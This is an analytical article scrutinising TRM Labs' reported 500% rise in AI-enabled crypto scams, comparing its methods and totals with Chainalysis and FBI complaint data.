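# TRM Labs' report of a 500% rise in AI-enabled crypto fraud

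## What TRM Labs reported and how a crypto scam works

TRM Labs is an American company that traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces, banks and crypto businesses. In January 2026 it reported that AI-enabled scam activity had risen by roughly 500% over the past year, to about six times its earlier level. In an AI-enabled scam, the scammer uses artificial intelligence, for example to write messages, keep up a conversation with a victim, or fake a face or voice. TRM's figure covers scams that involve cryptocurrency, which is digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. Many news outlets repeated the figure, and at least one linked it to a sum of money that has little to do with it.

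### The company

Esteban Castaño and Rahul Raina started TRM in San Francisco in 2018, four years after their main competitor, Chainalysis. According to *Crypto crime-fighting startup TRM Labs notches $1 billion valuation* (Schwartz, 2026), TRM gained a foothold partly by following many cryptocurrencies when Bitcoin was still far larger than the rest. TRM sells software that combines the public record of cryptocurrency transactions with the company's own intelligence about who is behind them. Ari Redbord (2024), TRM's head of policy, told Congress that the software covered 29 blockchains (the shared records on which cryptocurrencies run) and more than 70 million digital assets.

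Castaño told Schwartz that around 40% of TRM's customers are private companies and the rest are public bodies. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, began working with TRM soon after it launched, to avoid depending on Chainalysis alone. TRM Labs (2026) claimed in its funding announcement that its customers included police and national security agencies in more than 50 countries, along with Coinbase, PayPal and Visa.

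The 500% figure is commercially useful to TRM Labs. One week after publishing it, the company announced a $70 million investment that valued it at $1 billion, and Redbord repeated the figure to Fortune for its story on the deal, adding that this was "a civilization-level threat". *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by September investors had doubled the valuation and Castaño was calling AI "a second growth engine". In October TRM Labs launched Ardence, an investigation platform that it markets specifically for fighting AI-enabled crime. TRM's estimates may still be correct, but outsiders cannot easily check them because much of the intelligence behind them is proprietary.

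### The figure and the totals around it

The 500% figure first appeared in TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), a long survey dated 28 January that also covers sanctions, hacking, ransomware, drugs and terrorism. The chapter on scams mentions the figure in half a sentence. It gives no starting number and does not define "activity", so readers cannot tell whether reports, scams or dollars rose sixfold. The figure received wider coverage a month later, after TRM repeated it in an article, *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*. Cryptopolitan's *Crypto scams powered by AI soar 500%, TRM Labs reports* (2026), published on 26 February, has a typical headline.

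TRM Labs' January report estimated that about $35 billion in cryptocurrency went to scams in 2025, compared with $38 billion in 2024. The total was flat or slightly down in a year when AI-enabled activity supposedly grew sixfold. Both can be true if AI-enabled scams started from a small base, or if established scammers switched to AI without taking more money overall.

TRM also warns against reading the dip as a real decline, because victims often come forward weeks or months late and most never do. Another reason for caution is that the company's estimates for past years tend to grow as investigators link more addresses to crimes, and the 2024 figure has had a year longer to grow than the 2025 one.

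The $35 billion combines $23 billion that TRM had verified as fraud with $12 billion based on complaints from the public, including those on Chainabuse, a website that TRM runs, where victims and others report scam addresses. The February article gives about $30 billion for the same year and does not explain the difference, while a follow-up report in August, TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), gives $35 billion again. Other counts are lower still. Chainalysis's figure was $17 billion, as Garcia (2026) reported, and Americans' complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency fraud came to more than $11 billion, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

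The largest figure in circulation, $158 billion, is TRM Labs' estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025, up nearly 145% from $64.5 billion in 2024. Scams make up at most a little over a fifth of it. Flows to sanctioned organisations and jurisdictions grew by more than 400% to $93 billion, and this growth made up around four fifths of the total increase. A7A5, a Russian token pegged to the rouble, alone accounts for $72 billion. TRM Labs attributes the growth in sanctions-related flows largely to governments sanctioning more large entities and to its own progress in identifying the addresses of those already under sanctions. The illicit share of the cryptocurrency volume that TRM can identify fell from 1.3% to 1.2% over the same year.

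None of that is about AI, but TRM's February article puts the $158 billion and the 500% close together, and some readers combined the two figures. Quinn wrote in *AI Fraud Surges 500% as Criminals Supercharge Operations* of a 500% rise in AI-enabled fraud and "more than $150 billion lost". Most of the $158 billion was not lost, and the total includes trade payments by Russian companies.

### What the ledger shows

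The way cryptocurrency payments work limits what a company like TRM can count. The sender needs a wallet address, a string of characters that works roughly like an account number. Anyone can create one in seconds without giving a name. Each payment goes onto a public ledger, a permanent list that anyone can read, showing which address sent how much to which other address and when.

The ledger contains no names, so TRM's core work is attribution, which means linking an address to a known person, service or crime. Some links come from court files, sanctions lists and victims' reports. Investigators infer others from behaviour. If two supposedly separate services keep pooling funds in the same wallet, the same people probably run both. Occasionally there is a leak. Leaked internal messages let TRM identify a large group of addresses belonging to A7, the Russian payment network behind A7A5.

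A scam total such as the $35 billion is the dollar value of everything sent to addresses attributed to scams. It excludes money sent to addresses that nobody has yet linked to a crime. It also excludes money that a victim paid by bank transfer and the thief later converted into cryptocurrency, because TRM Labs leaves out crimes that begin in ordinary money.

Most victims pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, so a victim can think in dollars. Stablecoins made up about 84% of the verified money flowing into scams in 2025, up from about 70% a year earlier. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it, which is a risk for the thief. Exchanges are businesses that trade cryptocurrency and convert it to and from ordinary money. Many require new customers to pass an identity check with documents and a live selfie or video. The industry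 calls this KYC, for "know your customer".

The ledger doesn't record how a scammer persuaded the victim to pay, so evidence of AI use comes mostly from victims' descriptions. TRM has also seen scam wallets send money to sellers of deepfake services.

Two kinds of AI matter most in these scams. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, produces and responds to text. It can translate, imitate a tone and answer what the other person has just written. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or voice that imitates a person. Some deepfake tools work live, laying another face over the user's own during a video call.

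Scammers can also use AI as bait, which is easy to confuse with using it as a tool. In an AI-themed scam, the scammer offers the victim an AI product, such as a nonexistent trading bot, but may not use any AI. Some frauds use AI in both ways. In a case that a Chainabuse user reported in November 2023, a deepfake of Elon Musk urged viewers to invest in an AI-powered trading platform. TRM Labs' 2025 post *AI-enabled Fraud* estimates that the scammers probably took in more than $3.3 million over about seven months.

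### One victim, five stages

In a crypto scam, thieves pick a victim, make contact, build trust, take payment and then cash out by turning the cryptocurrency into money they can spend. Helen, an invented victim, is a 61-year-old widowed bookkeeper who posts photographs of her hikes.

A scammer first has to choose a victim, such as a woman whose public profile shows her town and hobby and suggests that she lives alone. A person can read a few dozen such profiles in a day. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could collect and summarise profiles in bulk and look for people who seem vulnerable. TRM Labs lists this among the things scammers "can" do, but describes no case of it.

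Then "Daniel" messages her to say he knows the trail in her latest picture. An LLM can write this message in fluent English whatever language the sender speaks, and can write a different message for each of a thousand other people.

Building trust takes the longest. Daniel writes every morning for seven weeks, remembers the name of Helen's late husband and occasionally mentions that his investments are doing well. This is a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, in which the scammer builds a relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Traditionally, a worker typed every message from a script. These workers were often in scam compounds, which are guarded sites where people, many of them trafficked, run online frauds. According to TRM Labs, AI chat has taken over these conversations. It adapts its replies to the victim's location and language, and stores what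 it learns about them from week to week.

When Helen asks for a video call, the scammer can appear with Daniel's face. People still work in this part of the business, though. TRM found women in Cambodia advertising themselves on Telegram, a messaging app, as "real face models" for such calls, with deepfake software to adjust their looks.

In the eighth week, Daniel shows Helen the trading site he uses. She opens an account at a genuine exchange, passes its identity check, buys $4,000 of a stablecoin and sends it to the address on Daniel's site. The address belongs to the scammers. Her balance on the site rises, so she sends $60,000 more. When she tries to withdraw money, a help desk tells her she must pay tax first, and she does. TRM Labs describes this progression from romance to investment to invented fees as the pattern of pig butchering. AI can design the site and answer help desk messages,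 but the payment doesn't require AI because Helen makes it herself. To her exchange, it looks like a customer moving her own money.

The last step is cashing out. The stolen stablecoins sit on a public ledger where the issuer could freeze them, so the thieves move them, often within 48 hours, through other addresses to an exchange or a broker who pays out ordinary money. AI can help by forging documents and faces for identity checks, but it is less clear how much it helps move the money. TRM Labs wrote in its February article that automation speeds up the transfers, but conceded that not all of it is advanced machine learning. In August, the company wrote that it had not yet observed ransomware gangs using AI to launder money on the ledger, probably because other software already automates that step.

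Many frauds are much quicker than Helen's. In June 2024, a victim lost money to a fake Elon Musk giveaway on YouTube. According to TRM's analysis, the address that received the money seems to have collected from several people within about 20 minutes. Viewers already trusted Musk, so the scammers didn't need seven weeks to build trust.

### The labour argument

TRM Labs attributes the growth to fraud needing less labour. Before LLMs, it argues, a big operation needed call centres, script libraries, recruits who spoke the right languages, managers to run the shifts, and someone awake to reply whenever a victim wrote. Each worker could handle only so many victims, so an operation had to hire more people to take in more money. Software can hold hundreds of conversations at once, and the cost of adding one more victim falls towards zero. Small groups can then work at a scale that only large scam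 centres used to reach.

The mechanism is plausible, but TRM does not show how strong it is. The article gives no figures for wages, response rates or cost per victim. TRM also says that the combination of AI and cryptocurrency makes victims less likely to get their money back. That advantage for scammers comes from cryptocurrency, whose payments settle quickly and are often irreversible, and they had it years before chatbots.

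TRM Labs has changed its position on whether AI creates new kinds of crime. In *Testimony of Ari Redbord*, Redbord told a House subcommittee in July 2025 that AI was "creating entirely new categories of criminal threat". Thirteen months later, The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI "has not invented new crimes" and had only removed the constraints on old ones.

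The later position fits the evidence better, including most of the scam cases in the 2025 testimony. Those cases involved a giveaway that promised to double the victim's bitcoin, a relative who called in distress, and an online romance that turned into an investment tip. In the most futuristic case, scammers used deepfakes to make an old trick, the forged order from the boss, much more convincing. An employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with deepfaked executives and authorised a transfer worth millions of dollars.

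The claim that AI has removed the labour limit is harder to accept as stated. If a shortage of labour had been holding scammers back, removing it should have made their takings jump, but TRM's own estimate for 2025 shows no jump. Late reporting may be hiding one. The number of separate pig-butchering scams that TRM Labs tracks grew by 164% over the past year, which could mean that small groups were entering the business or that TRM had become better at finding scams.

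Some of the work still needs people. In the ransomware chapter of its August report, TRM places the real bottleneck at the point where criminals convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. There they face identity checks and rely on "money mules" who lend them their accounts. A gang that can talk to ten times as many people like Helen still has to convert ten times as much money.

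## How the 500% figure was counted

The 500% claim has no starting number or unit, and neither appears in the methodology chapter of TRM Labs' January report. In that chapter, TRM Labs explains only how it adds up dollars and gives no rule for deciding whether a scam is AI-enabled.

Later versions of the claim did not explain how the figure was counted. In February, TRM Labs added that the rise reflected rapid integration of generative AI, "not a marginal adoption curve". Redbord told Schwartz of a 500% increase in "AI-enabled use in scams and fraud", which could mean that more scammers had taken up AI or that the same scammers were using it more. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, a summary of the January report, gives no percentage, only "a sharp rise".

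A 500% rise is a sixfold increase, not fivefold, because the rise is added to the original amount. A bigger problem is that the figure has no stated unit, so it could refer to scams, victims' reports or dollars. MetaMax, one of the largest pyramid schemes of 2024, took in close to $200 million and, according to TRM Labs, appears to have presented an AI-generated figure as its chief executive. It would add one to a count of scams, close to $200 million to a count of dollars, and anywhere from zero to several thousand to a count of victims' reports, depending on how many people noticed that the chief executive was fake. Even the dollar count would not isolate the effect of AI, because nobody knows how much MetaMax would have taken in with a human actor in the role.

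### How TRM builds its scam total

TRM says its dollar totals cover attributed addresses on five blockchains: Bitcoin, Ethereum, TRON, Binance Smart Chain and Polygon. Its investigators exclude later laundering and transfers that seem to stay within one criminal group, to avoid counting the same money more than once.

TRM Labs' 2025 scam total includes $23 billion of verified fraud, a figure based on its own work and on the Beacon Network, a TRM system that immediately alerts exchanges when police flag suspicious addresses. The other $12 billion, about a third of the total, is based on public complaints, and TRM calls it "alleged".

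TRM appears to count what the reported addresses received, not just the losses people reported. If so, a few complaints can add a lot of money to the total. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 reports from BitcoinAbuse, an older complaints site, to label 1,657 addresses by type of crime. Those addresses led to $510 million in criminal revenue that earlier research had missed, or roughly $300,000 per address. A mistaken complaint about a busy address could add just as much. To limit such mistakes, TRM keeps a list of legitimate addresses and websites that people might confuse with scams, and rejects reports against them.

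Neither part of the total depends on whether the scammer used AI, so TRM needs other evidence to count AI-enabled scams. The most obvious source is what victims write.

### The Chainabuse reports

TRM has published another one-year growth figure for AI scams, this time specifying what it counted. In 2025 TRM Labs wrote that reports on Chainabuse of scams using generative AI rose by 456% between May 2024 and April 2025 compared with the twelve months before. They had risen by 78% the year before. Redbord gave Congress the same two numbers that July and also described them as reports. A 456% rise is a 5.6-fold increase, and combined with the 78% rise, reports grew almost tenfold in two years.

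The 500% is probably a rounded or updated version of the 456%, though TRM has not connected the two. Both are one-year growth rates for AI-enabled scams, they are close in size, and TRM published them within about nine months of each other. But TRM wrote "activity" in January, having written "reports" before, and a period that ended in April 2025 doesn't fit "the past year" well in a report dated January 2026. The 500% could instead come from a new count running to December, or from a count of something else, such as the payments TRM has traced from scammers to sellers of deepfake services.

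If the inference is right, the figure has the same strengths and weaknesses as Chainabuse's data. The site opened in May 2022 with backing from several crypto companies, and anyone could use it to report a crypto scam (TRM Labs, *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool*, 2022). In October 2023 TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse to help supply reports to Chainabuse, which had received nearly 500,000 by then. Gomez and colleagues noticed that BitcoinAbuse had begun sending its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023.

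Some of the 78% growth may reflect more people using the site, because the starting period, May 2022 to April 2023, was Chainabuse's first year, and the BitcoinAbuse users arrived just after it ended. The 456% figure does not have this problem because it compares two periods almost entirely after the switch.

Complaints sites can grow quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. BitcoinAbuse received 20,641 reports in 2018 and 77,221 in 2019, nearly four times as many, years before ChatGPT. TRM has not said how fast Chainabuse as a whole grew while its AI reports rose 5.6-fold, or how many AI reports there were. A 456% rise could be an increase from 5,000 to 27,800 or from 50 to 278, and one widely seen deepfake on YouTube could account for the smaller increase.

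According to TRM Labs' *Parameters to filter information*, staff review every incoming report for spam and ban people who post it deliberately. They then label each report as from a vetted partner, checked by TRM's moderators, or unverified. Even a checked report is not guaranteed to be accurate. The moderators' criteria depend on the type of scam and the blockchain, and TRM does not mention a test for AI use. It has also not said whether the 456% figure includes unverified reports.

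The study of BitcoinAbuse gives some idea of how badly people can classify their own cases. Users had to choose one of six categories, and the site did not check their answers. Gomez and colleagues labelled 19,443 of the written descriptions and compared their labels with the users' choices. Most reports under "Sextortion", which means threats to release sexual images, were correctly classified, but "Blackmail-Scam" also contained mostly sextortion. Three other categories, including ransomware, consisted mainly of spam. Chainabuse is probably cleaner because TRM reviews its reports, but its users have a harder task if they have to judge whether a stranger used AI.

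Gomez and colleagues got better results by having an LLM read the descriptions. About 92% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 87% of the reports that belonged under each label. TRM may use a similar method to identify AI scams, but it doesn't say. But a classifier can't find what the victim didn't notice, and half of the descriptions on BitcoinAbuse were 30 words or fewer.

TRM's accounts of one fraud differ. Its 2025 post treats the fake Musk giveaway of June 2024 and the Musk deepfake that promoted an AI trading platform as separate cases. In his testimony, Redbord describes the June 2024 report as the one about the AI trading platform, although the amount stolen and the payment dates match the giveaway case. Someone sorting reports by whether scammers used AI as a tool or as bait would have classified the two versions differently.

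### If the figure measured dollars

If TRM instead meant that the money taken by AI-enabled scams rose 500%, its totals imply that those scams accounted for at most about 15% of the money taken by all scams in 2024. Scams took in $38 billion that year. If AI-enabled scams accounted for a share *s* of that, they took in $38*s* billion in 2024 and six times as much, $228*s* billion, in 2025. This cannot be more than the $35 billion total for all scams in 2025, so *s* cannot be more than 35 ÷ 228. With the $30 billion that TRM gave for 2025 in its February article, the limit is 13%.

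At the limit, every dollar stolen in 2025 would have gone to an AI-enabled scam. Smaller starting shares leave some money for the rest:

| AI-enabled share in 2024 | AI-enabled scams, 2024 to 2025 | All other scams, 2024 to 2025 | Change in other scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4bn to $2.3bn | $37.6bn to $32.7bn | −13% |
| 5% | $1.9bn to $11.4bn | $36.1bn to $23.6bn | −35% |
| 10% | $3.8bn to $22.8bn | $34.2bn to $12.2bn | −64% |
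| 15.4% | $5.8bn to $35bn | $32.2bn to $0 | −100% |

Other scams could have shrunk, since established gangs may have switched to AI. But if AI-enabled scams started with 10% of all scam money, their share would have reached about 65% by 2025, and the amount other scams took in would have fallen by nearly two thirds in a year.

TRM's figures for pyramid and Ponzi schemes make this harder to believe. These schemes took in $6.1 billion in 2025, 49% more than the year before. If they mostly ran without AI, they would account for half of the $12.2 billion left for scams without AI in the 10% row, and the rest of that category would have had to shrink by about 80%.

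A sixfold rise in AI-enabled scams fits much more easily within total scam money if their starting share was 1% or 2%. In the 1% row, they still make up less than 7% of scam money in 2025.

TRM's later comments suggest that the 500% figure did not measure dollars. In August TRM Labs wrote that growth in dollars is hard to attribute to AI, because the largest scams by value aren't "AI-branded", and that it therefore relies on report counts "rather than a single headline percentage". This fairly describes the problem with the January claim, and the August report does not repeat the 500%. One dollar figure in the report shows the difficulty. Reported losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that the base was very small and that one unusually large report had a big effect.

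### What victims notice

A count of reports can only include AI that somebody noticed. Helen, the invented victim in the romance-baiting example, could report that Daniel had cheated her, but she would have no way of knowing whether he or an LLM had written his messages. TRM Labs wrote in 2025 that deepfakes had historically been easier to detect than AI-written text, and that they were the most commonly reported type of AI scam. The Chainabuse count therefore probably misses most chatbot use.

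TRM argues that its count is a conservative floor because many victims never realise that scammers used AI on them. That is reasonable for the number of AI-enabled scams, but it doesn't show that the growth rate is also an underestimate. The growth rate is wrong if the proportion of victims who notice the AI changes between years. If one in ten notices in both years, both counts are far too low but the growth rate is still correct.

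The share of victims who noticed that a scam used AI may well have risen. Deepfakes became more familiar in these years, and the FBI and Europol ran campaigns to warn people about generative AI. If the share doubled from 10% to 20%, a 5.6-fold rise in reports would mean only a 2.8-fold rise in the scams themselves. The share could also have fallen as the fakes improved. If it halved, the scams would have risen about elevenfold. Nobody has measured whether the share rose or fell.

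Some reports mention AI even though the scammer may not have used it. A victim who becomes suspicious might paste the messages into ChatGPT, ask whether they look like a scam, and then mention this in the complaint. A simple search for "AI" or "ChatGPT" would pick up this report along with reports of deepfakes.

TRM Labs separated these cases in August 2026. Mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, while reports in which AI was part of the scam had grown about 13-fold. Around half of the increase in mentions came from victims using AI tools to investigate.

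With invented numbers, suppose that 4 of every 1,000 scam reports in 2022 mentioned AI, all because the scam used it. Few victims could have consulted ChatGPT that year, since it only came out at the end of November. Suppose that in 2025, 100 of every 1,000 reports mentioned AI, 52 because the scam used it and 48 because the victim had asked a chatbot for help.

TRM has not said whether it removed such reports before calculating the 456% or the 500% increase. If it did not, part of each increase could come from people using AI to protect themselves.

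TRM describes the 13-fold rise inconsistently, usually as growth in the share of scam reports but in one summary box as growth in the number of reports. If the total number of reports doubled over the period, a 13-fold rise in the share would be a 26-fold rise in the number.

The series also mixes AI-enabled scams with AI-themed ones, because TRM includes "AI-branded lures" along with deepfakes and chatbots. Of the crypto scams with a working website at the time of the August report, 17% claimed to sell an AI product, making AI products the third most common pitch after currency trading and fake exchanges. A scammer who renamed an old trading bot an "AI trading bot" would push the series up without using any AI.

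Even so, the figures are roughly consistent. If AI scam reports grew sixfold in 2025 and 13-fold between 2022 and 2025, they grew about 2.2-fold in the two years before 2025. Chainabuse's 78% rise, or 1.8-fold, covers a twelve-month period within those two years. This is only a loose check, because the periods don't line up exactly and one series may measure shares and the other numbers, but it makes it more likely that the 500% came from the same kind of data.

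### The Adoption Index

The August report also introduced the AI-in-Crime Adoption Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how far criminals have adopted AI. TRM scores scams, hacking, ransomware and the drug trade separately, each on three pillars. Prevalence is the share of known activity that involves AI. Lifecycle breadth is the number of stages of a crime, from choosing a target to cashing out, with evidence of AI use. Sophistication ranges from simple generated text to systems that act on their own. TRM combines the pillars into a weighted score and places each type of crime in one of three stages, called Horizon, Emerging and Mature.

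The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams are the only crime in the Mature stage. Hacking and ransomware are Emerging, while the drug trade is still at Horizon, partly because buyers distrust markets that look AI-generated.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. TRM's specialists review them all and make an assessment where they cannot measure AI use directly. The methodology doesn't give the weights. TRM scores each year only on evidence dated to that year, which keeps today's knowledge out of the score for 2024. But far more people were looking for criminal uses of AI in 2026 than in 2024, and the breadth score can rise whenever one of them documents a new use, even a rare one.

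TRM's definition of the top stage, "mature", has also become easier to meet. When Redbord described the same three stages to Congress in July 2025, it meant AI dominated the criminal activity, and he said no type of crime had fully reached that point. In the August 2026 report, it means "embedded and scaled". Scammers may have advanced a great deal between the two dates, but the new definition would have made the top stage easier to reach even if they hadn't.

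The index is most useful for comparing crimes and for showing which stages of a crime involve AI. It cannot be used to work out how many scams use AI or how much money they take. A rise in the score from 28 to 54 also does not mean that criminals use AI about twice as much, because a point on the scale does not represent a fixed amount of AI use.

For that reason, the 40% annual rise in TRM's report, which The Block put in its headline, doesn't mean much. TRM doesn't show the calculation, but 40% matches the average yearly growth from 28 to 54 over two years. The 500% and 40% figures measure different things, so they don't show that growth slowed.

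### How others retold the claim

Quinn presented TRM's total for all illicit payments as money lost, and also wrote that the surge in AI fraud "helped push" that total to its record. TRM's figures are evidence against the second claim, because its estimate for scams fell by $3 billion in the year the total rose by more than $90 billion.

The 500% figure also covers more than growth in the use of LLMs. TRM's sentence in the January report was about generative AI in general, and the next sentence covers fake images, cloned voices and deepfake videos as well as LLMs. If the figure comes from Chainabuse, LLM use is probably the part it measures worst.

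TRM's executives have encouraged people to treat a rise in reports as a rise in fraud. Redbord cited a rise in reports to Congress, then immediately said that the spread of generative AI tools had "directly fueled a surge in AI-enabled fraud". He may be right that fraud surged, but reports could also have risen because more people were looking out for AI.

### TRM's interests and its access

TRM has increasingly tied its business to AI crime. In 2023, its press releases called it a leader in "blockchain intelligence solutions". By September 2026, when TRM Labs (2026) announced its $2 billion valuation, it was calling itself "the AI investigations company". Castaño told Roberts that annual recurring revenue was about to reach $100 million, and that TRM was publicising the valuation as a "bat signal" to attract staff. The 500% figure helps TRM market itself this way, and TRM chose both the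 number and how much to disclose about it.

TRM also sees more than almost anyone else. Jarod Koopman, a senior investigator at the IRS, told Schwartz that without outside tracing tools his work would be "infinitely more time-consuming and inefficient". James Barnacle, head of the FBI's New York office, credited TRM and other companies with alerting the bureau to cryptocurrency donations to Hamas. Both men were vouching for TRM's ability to follow money, not for its statistics on AI, which depend much more on what victims write.

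TRM also has some commercial reasons to report smaller numbers. It sells to crypto businesses as well, many people in the industry resented the reports about Hamas, and Castaño himself said that cryptocurrency has "a real brand issue". Some of TRM's published findings complicate the idea that AI is taking over crime. It reported a lower scam total for 2025, found little AI in the drug trade, and cut its own 25-fold series roughly in half after removing victims who were using chatbots.

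The August report is more careful than the January one, and its figures support the claim that AI appears in scam reports much more often than it did in 2022. The 500% figure is believable as a one-year rise in such reports, but as a measure of growth in AI-enabled fraud, it is a guess that could be much too high or much too low.

TRM could settle much of this without revealing any secrets by publishing the yearly number of Chainabuse reports it classes as AI scams, the total number of reports, and the rule it uses to tell them apart. Outsiders could begin investigating on their own, because TRM offers a data feed of Chainabuse reports that can filter out unverified ones.

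## What other measurements show

Several organisations have measured crypto fraud, or criminals' use of AI, without relying on TRM's data. They traced payments, collected complaints, tested emails for machine-written text and read criminals' forums. Most found some growth in scammers' use of AI, but none reported a 500% rise in AI-enabled fraud in a year.

### Chainalysis's totals

Chainalysis, TRM's main competitor, puts the money going to crypto scams at about half of TRM's figure. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that Chainalysis had so far traced at least $14 billion sent to scams in 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion.

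The $17 billion is therefore partly a forecast of what Chainalysis will find later. According to the company's chapter on scams, published by Asia Times, Chainalysis first estimated that scams took in $9.9 billion in 2024. A year later, after linking more addresses to scams, it raised this to $12 billion, close to the $12.4 billion it had predicted. Its estimate for a given year grows by 24% on average from one annual report to the next, and $14 billion plus 24% is a little over $17 billion.

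The growth rate depends on which figures are compared. The first estimate for 2025 ($14 billion) is 17% higher than the revised figure for 2024 ($12 billion), but the 2024 figure has had an extra year to be revised upward. The first estimate for 2025 is 41% higher than the first estimate for 2024 ($9.9 billion), and the forecast for 2025 is 42% higher than the revised figure for 2024. The fairest estimate is a rise of about 40%.

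A similar correction could turn TRM's decline into growth. TRM's total fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but a 24% upward revision over the next year would bring the 2025 figure to about $43 billion, 14% more than in 2024. TRM's estimates may not rise at Chainalysis's rate, since about a third of its total comes from public complaints. Still, an 8% fall is weak evidence of a decline when ordinary revisions are three times as large.

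Some revisions are much bigger than the average. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from organisations that serve criminals, such as vendors on Huione, a marketplace where scammers buy technology and money-laundering services.

Chainalysis and TRM report similar totals for all crypto crime in 2025, $154 billion and $158 billion, but they differ far more on scams. TRM's inclusion of $12 billion in "alleged" fraud explains part of the gap, but its verified $23 billion is still well above the $14 billion that Chainalysis had traced. The address lists behind both figures are largely proprietary, so outsiders can't tell which payments account for the rest.

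Chainalysis also reported that payments to impersonation scams, in which thieves pose as a company or public body, grew by more than 1,400% in 2025, a much larger rise than TRM's 500%. Its main example is a wave of text messages demanding payment for E-ZPass, an American road toll system. The senders relied on cheap, ready-made kits for building fake websites, so one type of scam can evidently multiply in a year without AI being the obvious cause.

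### The 60% share

In May 2025 Chainalysis published its own estimate of AI use. According to Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*, scammers who used AI received 60% of the money that victims sent to known scam wallets, up from a little more than 20% in 2024. Jakobson also wrote that the number of successful AI scams had risen by almost 200%, but this misreads the data. That increase was in the share of the money, which doesn't show how the number of scams changed.

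This estimate and TRM's 500% cannot both measure the dollars going to AI-enabled scams. If the AI share of scam money triples, the amount can grow sixfold only if total scam money also doubles, and neither company found an increase close to that. With TRM's totals, a rise in the AI share from 20% to 60% would take AI-enabled scams from $7.6 billion to $21 billion, a 2.8-fold increase. With Chainalysis's totals of $12 billion and $17 billion, the increase would be 4.3-fold, from $2.4 billion to $10.2 billion.

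Chainalysis published its share in May, and TRM's year probably ended in December or January, so the share may have kept rising after May. But if TRM's totals are right, that can't explain a 500% (sixfold) rise. Even if scammers who used AI had taken every dollar stolen in 2025, the amount would have grown only 4.6-fold, from $7.6 billion to $35 billion. With Chainalysis's totals, a sixfold rise is possible, but the AI share would have to reach about 85%.

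Both claims could still be true if TRM was counting reports, which seems likely. But the 60% is also hard to check. It is based on classifying scammers, so a gang's whole income might count even if the gang used only one AI-generated photograph.

It is also unclear how Chainalysis knew which scammers used AI. Burns Koven told the Senate that many scammers pay for AI tools through traditional channels, and that only a subset pay with cryptocurrency, which Chainalysis can see. Chainalysis uses those visible purchases to compare scams with and without payments to AI vendors, but the purchases don't show what share of all scams use AI. Jakobson's article does not explain how the company classified scams without visible purchases.

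### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of those losses, up 22%.

In 2025 the FBI also began labelling complaints "AI Related". It gave the label to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI has no count for earlier years, so its data can't be used to check the 500% rise.

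The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so it also covers victims who asked a chatbot for advice and victims of fake AI trading bots.

Older victims were less likely to mention AI. The AI label applied to 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over and 2.4% of all other complaints. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to notice it or think it worth mentioning. If older people are less likely to notice or mention it, a change in complainants' ages could change the AI count even if scammers did nothing differently.

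The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, since investment fraud, where losses are large, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Among romance scam complaints, the average was lower for those that mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall. These figures give little support to the idea that AI makes each fraud much more lucrative, although many complaints not labeled as AI-related probably involved AI too.

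Most of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency. The FBI puts losses involving both at $659 million in its chapter on AI and $742 million in its chapter on cryptocurrency, and does not explain the difference. By either figure, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 6% of reported crypto losses.

That is a tenth of Chainalysis's 60%. Both figures could be right if the cases in which victims mention AI make up only about a tenth of the dollars lost to scammers who use it. The FBI favours this kind of explanation. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI wrote that this demonstrated how many victims don't realise AI may be involved. It doesn't, because the gap would look the same if most scammers weren't using AI. Many victims surely do miss it, but we can't tell how many from the complaints.

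The FBI's data on crypto investment fraud, the category that includes most romance-baiting scams, is more useful because it covers more than one year. Losses rose by 25%, from about $5.8 billion to $7.2 billion, while complaints rose by 48%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%, to roughly $117,000. One would expect this pattern if AI let scammers reach more people, including some with less money, or if people with smaller losses had become more willing to complain.

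By contrast, Chainalysis found that the average payment to a scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, as Asia Times reports. The two averages don't contradict each other, because one victim may make dozens of payments and Chainalysis counts payments worldwide.

Chainalysis's worldwide total also probably leaves out a large part of the losses, judging by American complaints. The $11.4 billion in crypto losses reported to the FBI is two thirds of the $17 billion that Chainalysis expects to find for the whole world, even though many victims live elsewhere and many Americans never complain. The FBI's figure is higher partly because it covers more kinds of crime, including extortion and ransomware. Its cryptocurrency label requires only "some reference to virtual currency". The FBI also warns that the $1.4 billion reported for recovery scams, in which thieves offer to get a victim's stolen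 money back, may include losses from the original fraud. Even so, crypto investment fraud alone cost Americans $7.2 billion.

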